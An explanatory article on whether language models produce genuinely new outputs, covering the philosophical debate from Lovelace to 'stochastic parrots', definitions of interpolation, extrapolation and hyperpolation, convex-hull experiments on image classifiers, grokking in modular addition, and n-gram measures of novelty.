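# Whether a Language Model's Outputs Are Genuinely New: Interpolation, Recombination and Novel Inference

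## What the dispute is about and what "new" is measured against

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which developers build from a substantial part of everything people have written. Since these systems began to produce fluent essays, working code and mathematical proofs, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have disagreed about how to describe the results. Some hold that a model only rearranges its source material, while others think it sometimes arrives at things the material does not contain. The answer matters for judging how much credit a scientific result from an AI system deserves, and whether a model that draws only on public knowledge can add to a danger. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "new", which people use in several senses, often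 within a single argument.

### How a language model learns and writes

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field by two philosophers, describes how a language model works. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). After "To be or not to", a trained model might put most of the probability on "be".

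During training, an optimisation algorithm compares the network's prediction with the actual next token in the text and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual token. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Pretraining repeats this step over websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words, and produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train the base model further on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked. The training corpus is all the text used in both stages.

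A trained model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the program appends it to the text and starts again. The simplest procedure always takes the most probable token, but many systems draw at random after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently each time, and a high temperature makes unusual wording more common. Random sampling easily produces sentences that nobody has written before.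 The dispute is mostly about why the model gave a particular continuation a high probability, which sampling does not explain.

No corpus contains every sentence that a user might type, so a useful model has to generalise, or predict well on text outside its training corpus. Millière and Buckner contrast this with "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Blockhead holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they also produce text that is not in their corpora. One experiment in the survey shows generalisation on a small scale. Models trained only on text in which subject and verb are adjacent still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated them.

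### Two descriptions of one sentence

A training corpus might contain two documents about a railway, one giving the train time from A to B as two hours and the other giving the time from B to C as three. A user asks about the journey from A to C, and the model outputs, "With no wait between trains, A to C takes five hours." No document contains that sentence or gives the five-hour figure in other words, but the figure follows from the two documents.

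One observer says the model recombined what it had read, since the places, the two durations and the phrasing were all in the corpus. Another says the model worked something out, since the figure of five hours was not in the corpus. Both are right about the documents and the output. They disagree about how the model got from one to the other, or about how much that process should count.

Doubts about machine originality are older than electronic computers. In the early 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer designed by Charles Babbage. She thought the engine could not originate anything but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She also pointed out that it could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, if somebody knew the series of operations, and she expected that arranging known truths for the machine would give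 people a new understanding of how those truths relate. She could have accepted that an engine instructed to add would produce the five-hour answer, but she would have credited the person who gave the instruction.

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in the paper that proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. He thought the evidence available to her gave her no reason to credit machines with originality, but did not show that they could not have it. He then took up a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked whether anyone can be sure that his own original work did not grow from a "seed planted in him by teaching", or come from applying well-known general rules. This is a good reply to anyone who applies the objection only to machines, but it leaves open the possibility that neither people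 nor machines originate much.

Turing preferred to discuss whether machines can surprise us. He said they often surprised him, largely because he calculated hastily and wrongly what they would do. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for untried numbers by studying earlier ones. A machine can thus follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable to the people watching it. But surprise depends on what the observer has already worked out, and Turing's own surprises came partly from assumptions he had made and forgotten. He traced the belief that machines cannot surprise us to the fallacy that a person who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He wrote that people who assume this then see no virtue in merely working out consequences.

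A popular objection derived from Lovelace's remark is that computers do only what their programs tell them to do. The philosopher Margaret Boden replied in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that a program determines what a computer can do, but this doesn't mean the programmer spells out each result. Her example was AARON, a program that makes coloured drawings. Its creator, Harold Cohen, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. Nobody writes a language model's weights by hand, so a critic today is more likely to trace a good output to the people who wrote the training text than to the programmers.

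*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known statement of that criticism. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely the forms are to combine and "without any reference to meaning". It argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that the training data contain only the forms. It attributes the apparent coherence of the output to readers, who cannot help treating fluent text as the work of someone with something to convey. In the WHYY public radio piece *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, the linguist Emily Bender makes the broader claim that such systems put information together by probability and do not reason or create.

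The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper dates from the period of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, and its claim is narrower than people often take it to be. The parrot description implies that a model means nothing by its words, but the wording can still be new, because stitching old sequences together produces new ones. The claim also rests mainly on what goes into training, with little study of what a trained network can do. Millière and Buckner criticize a related inference, which they call the redescription fallacy, that a model pretrained to predict tokens does nothing else and therefore cannot reason. This inference leaves out posttraining and treats the training objective as a full account of what the system does. A network might lower its prediction error on arithmetic text by memorizing sums or by learning to add, and the objective does not determine which.

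The more careful sceptics whom Millière and Buckner discuss accept that models produce new text, but argue that they do so by interpolation, in the loose sense that they predict well for cases sufficiently similar to the training examples and do not generalise reliably beyond them. As evidence they cite brittleness, since small changes to the phrasing or structure of a task have made performance collapse. Most of the tests the survey uses to support this point date from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence that success on a familiar task can mislead than of what the newest models can do. At the other end of the debate, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that, by reasonable standards, there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Even if they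 are right, that would not settle where the five-hour sentence came from, because intelligent people also repeat things from memory.

### New to the corpus, new in print, new to a reader

A sentence is new only relative to some body of material or some person, just as a town is north only relative to another place. A claim of novelty is incomplete without this reference point.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden drew the distinction that most later writers start from. A surprising and valuable idea is P-creative, for psychological, if it is new to the person who has it, however many others had it earlier. It is H-creative, for historical, if so far as we know nobody had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep with someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit for the image even though Shakespeare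 had it first. But Boden adds that we might withhold the credit if an adult had been talking around the topic with her and had slipped one or more of the key ideas into the conversation.

For a language model, the training corpus is the closest equivalent to what the girl had read, and the prompt to the adult's hints. A model retains only part of its corpus, so a sentence may appear there and leave no recoverable trace in the weights, just as a person may completely forget a line they have read. The corpus is still a more practical reference point than the weights, because one can in principle search it, whereas nobody can list everything the weights retain.

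The five-hour sentence is new relative to the training corpus by construction. But if the railway printed a timetable years ago that included the A to C journey, and no copy entered the corpus, the sentence is not new relative to the published record. The model is then in the same position as the girl with *Macbeth*. A corpus may also include unpublished private text, so an output can copy the corpus and still be the first appearance of a fact in print.

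Whether the sentence is new also depends on who reads it. A clerk at the station in A has known the figure for years, but a traveller who has seen neither document learns something from the sentence. The same output is therefore old to the clerk and new to the traveller, whatever the facts about the model. A third person has read both documents but never put them together, and philosophers disagree about whether a conclusion that already follows from what someone accepts can count as new.

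A reference point also needs a date, since the record keeps growing after a corpus is collected, and it has to be one that somebody can check. Developers often keep their corpora private, so outsiders tend to search the web or the literature instead and report the result as if it were about the training data. Any such search can show only that an output is new "so far as we know", as Boden puts it.

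### Four questions about one output

Even with a fixed reference point, people who ask whether an output is new may be asking about its form, its content, its origin or its worth, and the answers can differ.

The five-hour sentence is new in form if the corpus does not contain that sequence of words. This standard is easy to meet. Even if the corpus had contained the old timetable, "you will need five hours to get from A to C" could still have been a new sequence, though anyone who had the timetable would have learned nothing new from it.

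Content is new if the corpus does not state it in any wording. The five-hour figure is new in this sense as long as the timetable is not in the corpus. Checking this takes more than matching strings, because someone has to judge which sentences make the same claim. New content can also be false. If the model samples an unlucky token and outputs "six hours", that figure is also absent from the two documents.

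The sentence alone doesn't show whether the model inferred the figure or retrieved it, because that depends on the process that produced it. If the timetable was in the corpus, the model might have repeated the printed figure, or it might have added the two legs anyway. If the timetable wasn't there, the model might have added the legs, or it might have produced "five" because five hours is a common length for a train journey. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea between computations that depend on the particular contents, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat", and computations that apply one procedure whatever the contents are, as addition does. An experimenter can look for the difference by changing the journey times in the documents. With legs of four and seven hours, a procedure that adds gives eleven, while a fixed association still gives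 five.

Researchers can also look inside the network. In one study that Millière and Buckner describe, a network learned to follow chains of variables in short programs, where one variable points to another and the last holds a value. It began with shallow rules of thumb, then developed a general mechanism that didn't depend on the particular variables and values. Millière and Buckner are cautious about extending this result to models trained on ordinary text, because the network had trained on a single formal task. Models trained on ordinary text can have a general circuit for syllogisms, but stored knowledge of the world can override it when the two conflict. Written steps such as "2 + 3 = 5" are not enough to show that a model reasoned its way to an answer, because their validity can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right.

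Part of the disagreement about inference is also about what the word means. The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that to infer something, a reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion. If language models have no beliefs, they infer nothing on this account, even if they always add correctly. Other accounts require only the right kind of computation. Models are more likely to qualify under these accounts, and experiments can test whether they do.

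Whether an output is new is separate from whether it matters to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a meaningless string of letters as an example of something new and worthless, and quotes Immanuel Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". A random string may be new relative to every corpus, library and reader that has ever existed. The traveller who has to be in C by noon would need the five-hour figure just as much if the model had copied it from the old timetable.

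## Interpolation and extrapolation, and why they depend on how the data are described

Sceptics who say that language models only interpolate use the word loosely. In mathematics, a model interpolates when a new case lies among the known ones. Researchers have tested whether neural networks do this, mostly with image classifiers, and have drawn opposite conclusions from compatible measurements because they described the same images with different sets of numbers. A case can lie among the known ones under one description and outside them under another.

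### Where a new case can lie

Suppose a railway wants to predict a journey's duration from its distance and number of intermediate stops. It has timed three journeys: 100 km with no stops, 300 km with no stops, and 100 km with eight stops. These journeys are the points (100, 0), (300, 0) and (100, 8) in a plane, and the railway wants to predict the duration at other points.

A weighted sum of known points x₁, …, xₙ has the form

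x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ.

If the weights α₁, …, αₙ add up to one, the sum is an affine combination. An affine combination with no negative weights is a convex combination, or weighted average. The convex hull of the points is the set of all their convex combinations, and the affine hull is the set of all their affine combinations. For the three timed journeys, the convex hull is a triangle and the affine hull is the whole plane.

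A journey of 150 km with two stops lies inside the triangle, because it equals 0.5 × (100, 0) + 0.25 × (300, 0) + 0.25 × (100, 8). Predicting its duration is interpolation. A journey of 300 km with eight stops equals −1 × (100, 0) + 1 × (300, 0) + 1 × (100, 8). The negative weight puts it outside the triangle, so predicting its duration is extrapolation by the geometric definition. Most people would still call this a recombination of familiar features, because the railway has already timed a 300 km journey and one with eight stops, though never one with both.

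If the railway had timed only non-stop journeys, of 100, 200 and 300 km, all its points would lie on one line, their affine hull. A non-stop journey of 400 km would lie further along that line, and a 200 km journey with four stops would lie off it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls prediction off the line hyperpolation and uses "extrapolation" only for points outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull. Most other writers call everything outside the convex hull extrapolation.

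These terms describe where the new point lies, regardless of how the prediction is made. The railway could average its known times, fit a formula or ask an experienced driver.

### Four other meanings of "interpolation"

In much of machine learning, a model interpolates its training data if it reproduces every training answer without error. A program that stores the three known durations and answers "zero minutes" for every other journey interpolates in this sense. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the hull definition and warn against confusing it with zero training error, which concerns only cases the model has already seen.

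François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* uses "interpolation" for movement along a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Ord's example of a manifold is the set of positions of all mobile phones, which lie on the curved surface of the Earth. The point halfway between a phone in London and one in Sydney is in the convex hull of the two, but it is deep underground, so it is not on the manifold. Similarly, *Fundamentals of machine learning*, Manning's page for the relevant chapter of Chollet's book, explains that averaging two handwritten digits pixel by pixel usually gives something that is not a digit, while every point on the manifold of digits is one. On Chollet's account, a deep network generalises because it learns an approximation of this manifold and interpolates along it. For the same reason, he holds, it can make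 sense only of inputs very close to those it trained on.

Statisticians often care about the support of a distribution, roughly the set of cases that the process behind the data can produce. A journey with two and a half stops lies inside the railway's triangle but outside the support, since no train makes half a stop. A journey of 300 km with eight stops lies outside the triangle but may be an ordinary journey that the railway has not timed yet. So whether a case lies inside the hull does not determine whether it is in distribution.

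One can also take the hull over whole collections of data instead of single cases, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) does. If cows stand on grass in 90% of one collection of photographs and 80% of another, the share in any mixture of the two is between 80% and 90%. A collection with 70% is outside that range, but it is still an affine combination of the two, with weights of −1 and 2. The paper's method trains models to withstand shifts outside the hull, so that a classifier does not rely on the grass to recognise the cow.

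The remaining meaning concerns the method of prediction. A kernel machine is a program that keeps its training examples and compares each new case with them. Its prediction has the form

y = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b,

where x is the new case, xᵢ is a training example, K measures how similar the two are, and aᵢ and b are numbers set in training. (Some kernel machines pass the result through one further function.) Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that neural networks can be written in this form too. Gradient descent is the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights in training, and each of its steps is the sum of one small push from each training example. A push from example xᵢ also changes the prediction for x, and the change is large if the two predictions respond to the weights in similar ways. Adding up these effects over the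 whole of training gives the final prediction. The similarity measure is therefore

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt,

where ∇y(x) lists how strongly the prediction for x responds to each weight, and the integral runs over the course of training. The term b is the prediction of the untrained network.

The theorem is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps, and it requires the prediction to vary smoothly with the weights and the error to vary smoothly with the prediction. Domingos extended it to training on random subsets of the data but left open whether it holds for other variants of gradient descent. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) derives a version for steps of ordinary size, with an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes.

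Domingos concluded that the result casts doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new ways of representing data. The formula supports this conclusion less than it appears to. In an ordinary kernel machine the numbers aᵢ are fixed once training ends, but Domingos points out that in the theorem they and b change with each new case. Courtois and colleagues add that the aᵢ can be negative. The prediction for a new case can therefore lie well outside the range of the training answers. The formula describes how the training examples jointly produced a prediction, and it is compatible with many different computations inside the finished network. In experiments by Courtois and colleagues, networks solved simple tasks perfectly, but on a harder one, recovering a shape from its boundary, they failed on examples too different from those in training.

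### How often new points fall inside the hull

The hull definition is the easiest of the five to test, since one can compute whether a point lies inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues start from a theorem that Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988 about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls in the convex hull of N earlier ones approaches one if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and zero if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 10^13 points. The theorem describes a limit, so the formula is only a rough guide for any particular d. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 dimensions, it gives a threshold of more than 10^115 points.

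A point lies outside the hull of the known points if it is further out than all of them in some direction. A line has only two directions to check, but in hundreds of dimensions there are so many that almost every new point is further out than all the known points in at least one.

Real images are not scattered evenly in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They turned each image into 512 numbers, either with a trained network or by mixing the pixels at random, then picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers. The table gives the percentage of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

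| Images | How the 512 numbers arise | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | trained network | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| MNIST | random mixing | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR | trained network | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| CIFAR | random mixing | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| ImageNet | trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |
| ImageNet | random mixing | 81 | 48 | 22 |

With just 30 of the 512 numbers, most test images are already outside the hull, and for two of the three collections the trained network makes this more common. Since networks classify such images very well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the networks extrapolate almost all the time, and that being inside the hull does not indicate how well a model will do.

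Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, also found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull of its training set, and measured the distances. The most distant CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units from the hull, around a quarter of the greatest distance between two training images. That is a moderate distance, and Yousefzadeh distinguishes this kind of extrapolation from asking a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans.

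Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, reached the opposite conclusion for small networks trained on the same kinds of images. Each network's last hidden layer, just before its decision, described an image with 128 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress these to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct all 128. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier as accurate as before. Nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images when the compressed descriptions had up to eight numbers, and about half did when they had 16.

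Both results can be right because bending a space can change which points lie between others. Suppose a network receives a single number t and represents it internally as the pair (t, t²). The training values are t = 0 and t = 2, and the new value is t = 1, which lies between them. Inside the network, the training points are (0, 0) and (2, 4), and the new point is (1, 1). The straight segment between the training points passes through (1, 2), not (1, 1), so the new point is outside their hull. Adding other training values would not bring it inside, because no point on this curve is an average of other points on it. In effect, Bonnasse-Gahot's autoencoder recovers t, while Balestriero and colleagues work with the pair.

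The two studies also differ less in their figures than in their conclusions. Balestriero and colleagues found 81% to 95% of test images inside the hull when each image was described by 10 numbers, and Bonnasse-Gahot found nearly all inside when using eight. Few points are extreme in a space with few dimensions, so part of Bonnasse-Gahot's result follows from the compression.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that, when images were described with 16 numbers and about half the test images were outside the hull, an image's distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether it was inside the hull. An image outside the hull but close to a training image was likely to be classified correctly, while one inside the hull but far from every training image was more likely to be misclassified. This supports what critics loosely claim, that networks do best near their training data,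 at least for small image classifiers. But distance, like hull membership, depends on the numbers chosen to describe each image.

### Ord's hyperpolation

A prediction off the line or plane that contains all the data may seem impossible, since no known case varies in that direction. Ord's main example shows how it can work. Scientists measure a wavy curve very precisely and find that it fits

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

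They then ask what the curve would look like if it were a slice through a surface with a second coordinate, y. Since 400 is 20², they can replace it with y² and treat the curve as the slice at y = 20 or y = −20. The surface is

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²)),

which is a circular ripple like the one around a stone dropped in a pond. In terms of the distance r from the centre, it is just cos(r). The whole surface is simpler than the slice, because the arbitrary number 400 has gone.

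Another surface also fits every measurement exactly. If the scientists assume that nothing changes in the new direction, the curve becomes a corrugated sheet. At the centre, where x and y are both zero, the ripple has height 1 and the sheet has height cos(20), about 0.41. Ord prefers the ripple because it is simpler, and compares the reasoning to abduction, or inference to the best explanation. He accepts that infinitely many surfaces fit the data, but the same is true of curves through a set of points in ordinary interpolation.

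Ord argues that AI systems are weak at going beyond the flat space or manifold of their data. Machine learning models do best on inputs that look like draws from the process behind their training data, and points off the flat space or manifold are the least likely to look that way. For a system that generates art or ideas, part of the difficulty is judging the results, because a new work's quality is easier to judge when the work is close to known good works than when it departs from all of them, as Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* did.

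Ord supported the argument in 2024 by noting that general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. AI systems proved major open conjectures in 2026, so that observation no longer supports it. Either models have become better at hyperpolation, or important mathematics needs less of it than Ord supposed. Deciding between these explanations would require coordinates for the space of mathematical ideas, and there is no standard set.

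Ord describes a case in which the classification depends on the reference point. Some models generate a short video from one photograph. All the pixels in the photograph belong to a single moment, so every later frame is hyperpolation relative to the photograph. But these models were trained on starting images paired with the frames that followed them, and Ord thinks they probably interpolate and extrapolate relative to those examples.

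### Text has no hull until someone turns it into numbers

A digital photograph is already a list of brightness values, but we must choose how to turn sentences into points before we can ask whether a sentence lies in the hull of a corpus.

Computers give each token a number, but the numbering is arbitrary. If "cat" is 12, "five" is 13 and "train" is 14, then "five" lies halfway between "cat" and "train", but renumbering the vocabulary can change that. Another method represents a sentence by how often each word occurs in it. This puts "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" at the same point, so the second sentence does not count as new if the corpus contains the first, even though it describes a different event.

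A more faithful method, called one-hot encoding, represents each word as a list with one place for every word in the vocabulary, with a one in that word's place and zeros elsewhere. A sentence is a string of these lists. A weighted average of different sentences contains fractions, but a real sentence contains only ones and zeros, so no sentence can be a weighted average of others. Under this description, every new sentence is outside the hull, whether it states a discovery or only changes one name in an existing sentence.

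The affine hull doesn't help here either. Suppose a language has two words, A and B, and the corpus contains the sentences AA, AB and BA. In one-hot encoding, BB equals AB + BA − AA. BB is outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, for the same reason as the railway's 300 km journey with eight stops. If the corpus is varied enough, the affine hull contains every possible sentence, so no text could be hyperpolation.

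Language models use a learned description instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a token or a longer text, and researchers often compare meanings by measuring distances between embeddings. A corpus has a hull in embedding space, but the hull depends on the model, the layer and the number of dimensions. The image experiments suggest that choosing 10 dimensions rather than 30 can change whether a new text falls inside it.

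Whether the five-hour train journey is interpolation or extrapolation also depends on how it is described. Under one-hot encoding, it is extrapolation because the corpus lacks that sequence of words. If journeys are described only by their duration, it is also extrapolation, because the corpus gives two and three hours and five is outside that range. But if the task is described as adding a pair of numbers, and the corpus contains sums such as 1 + 1, 1 + 9, 9 + 1 and 9 + 9, it is interpolation, because the pair (2, 3) is well inside the convex hull of those pairs.

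### Grue, similarity and no free lunch

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to doubt that finding the natural description of the data can settle the matter. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman introduced the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. If the date is midnight tonight, every emerald examined so far is also grue. The evidence fits both patterns equally well, but a person who continues the green pattern expects an emerald first examined tomorrow to be green, while a person who continues the grue pattern expects it to be blue.

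Whether the definition of a color word has to mention a date depends on which words we start with. Defining "grue" in terms of "green" and "blue" requires a date, which makes it seem artificial. But Goodman also defined "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's answer was that people project the words that have become entrenched through past use. On this account, the choice of "green" over "grue" comes from how people have used the words rather than from the emeralds.

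In a later essay, *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), Goodman also argued that calling two things similar tells us little until someone names the respects in which they are alike, since any two things are alike in some respects. At an airport, for example, an onlooker may compare bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about ownership and destination. Calling an output "close to the training data" is likewise incomplete until someone names the respects in which it is close.

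Arithmetic gives an exact example of this dependence on description. Multiplication modulo 5 means multiplying two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 5. Under this rule, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all powers of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2² and 3 = 2³. Multiplying two of them therefore amounts to adding their exponents modulo 4, so relabelling each number with its exponent turns the multiplication table into an addition table. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables like these, with every number replaced by a meaningless symbol. They point out that multiplication modulo a prime p and addition modulo p − 1 are then the same task for the network. Whether it learned to add or to multiply depends on how people label the symbols.

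The no-free-lunch theorems express the general point mathematically. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996. If a learner has seen some cases and must predict the rest, and every possible way of filling in the rest is equally likely, then all learning methods do equally well on average. For example, two unseen yes-or-no cases can be filled in four ways. Any pair of guesses gets both right in one of them, one right in two, and none right in one, so even a careful method averages one right out of two, the same as flipping a coin.

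In practice, the possible ways to fill in the unknown cases are not equally likely, and learning works when a method favours the patterns that actually occur. The theorem means that no learner, human or machine, can infer unknown cases from the data alone, so it cannot show that only machines are confined to their data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* likewise starts from the premise that no model can generalise to arbitrary new conditions, so a model's designers have to assume something about which conditions may arise.

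Power and colleagues also found tables that their networks did not learn to complete in the training time allowed. In one, each cell held the remainder when x³ + xy² + y is divided by 97. Even when trained on 95% of the cells, the network only memorised them, as if the table were random. A person who knew the formula could fill in all the missing cells with a calculator.

### One addition table under several descriptions

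The networks did well on other tables, and researchers have since worked out in detail how a network fills one of them. The task is addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112. When a sum exceeds 112, one subtracts 113, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The table has 113 rows and 113 columns, or 12,769 cells.

Power and colleagues had found that a network can memorise part of such a table and, much later, begin to fill in the missing cells correctly. They called this grokking. In their most striking example, a table of division modulo 97, the network answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do the same for the other half.

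In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. They used one-hot encoding, so the input did not encode the fact that 5 comes after 4. The network soon got all of the roughly 3,800 training cells right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 training passes, its accuracy on the other cells rose to nearly 100%.

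The researchers then examined the weights to find out how the network did it. It turns each number into an angle, much as the hour determines the angle of a clock's hand. Number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the hand goes round as a runs from 0 to 113. The network stores the angle as its cosine and sine. To add two numbers it adds their angles, which it can do with multiplication and subtraction because

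cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and a similar formula gives the sine. For 60 and 70 with k = 1, the hand turns 60/113 of a circle and then another 70/113. It has then gone round once and stopped at 17/113.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. With one value of k, neighbouring candidates would score almost as well. The network uses five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the scores. The waves all peak at the correct sum and largely cancel elsewhere.

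Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed all the others instead. This is much stronger evidence than correct answers alone, because it links the answers to a particular computation.

Nanda and colleagues also followed the computation through training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it developed the angle method while its accuracy on missing cells hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when training removed the memorised answers. Weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps pulling all the weights towards zero, drove this removal because the angle method needs smaller weights than a memorised list. Both solutions fit the training cells, just as "green"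 and "grue" both fit the emeralds, but weight decay favoured the one that also works elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on this task without weight decay or a similar constraint, though Power and colleagues did see it on division in a much longer run without weight decay.

If we describe the missing cell for 60 + 70 by its row and column numbers, it has known cells on all sides, so it lies inside their convex hull and the network has filled a gap. But averaging the neighbours would not always work. Modulo 113, 56 + 56 is 112 and 56 + 58 is 1, while the cell between them, 56 + 57, is 0.

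In the one-hot encoding that the network actually received, the same cell is outside the hull, as is every missing cell. It is still an affine combination of known cells, namely the cell for 60 + 1 plus the cell for 2 + 70 minus the cell for 2 + 1. Combining their answers in the same way gives 61 + 72 − 3 = 130, which is 17 on this clock. A person could fill in the whole table this way from suitable sets of three known cells without thinking of it as addition, but this works for every cell only because the table follows the rule of addition.

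After the network adds the angles, the description changes again. The sum 60 + 70 lands on the same point on the circle as 10 + 7, 100 + 30 and every other pair that gives 17. There are 113 such pairs, and about 34 of them were in the training set. In this learned description, the missing cell coincides with some of the known cells, so it is neither between them nor beyond them.

The other meanings of "interpolation" don't distinguish memorising from calculating either. The network had zero errors on its training cells both before and after it learned the angle method. The missing cells were within the distribution throughout, because the researchers chose the training cells at random from the whole table. The network was trained with AdamW, one of the variants that Domingos's theorem does not strictly cover, though he thought the theorem probably extends to such variants. If it does, the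 finished network is both a weighted sum over its training cells and a device that adds angles.

A sudden late improvement does not by itself show that a model has learned a procedure of this kind. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing a new case with known ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that networks that succeed on modular addition develop different circuits under different training settings, and proposes one abstract account that covers all of these circuits.

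The choice of description also affects what researchers see inside a network. Earlier studies found that networks that had learned modular multiplication used all frequencies, not a small set like the five used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the order in which the researchers had arranged the numbers. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, as in the example with powers of 2, a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

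The rule that Nanda and colleagues found covers every cell of the table, including the 70% left out of training. It doesn't extend beyond the table, because the network has 113 number symbols and cannot take another as input. A person who understood clock addition could also add on a clock with 114 hours.

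## New wording and new sentence structure

An output has syntactic novelty if its word sequences or sentence structures don't appear in the training text, regardless of what they mean. Researchers can test for this by searching the training text for the same words or the same arrangement of nouns and verbs, without representing sentences as points in a space. These searches show that models routinely produce new wording. Researchers disagree more about how much models also copy, how they compare with human writers, and how valuable new wording is.

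### Counting new word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, so "the train" is a 2-gram, or bigram. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. Suppose a corpus consists of three sentences:

- the train from A to B takes two hours
- the train from B to C takes three hours
- the bus from A to C is slow

A model outputs "the train from A to C takes five hours". This sentence has nine words and therefore eight bigrams. Two of them, "takes five" and "five hours", are absent from the corpus, so the bigram novelty is 2/8, or 25%.

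| n | n-grams in the output | New n-grams | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

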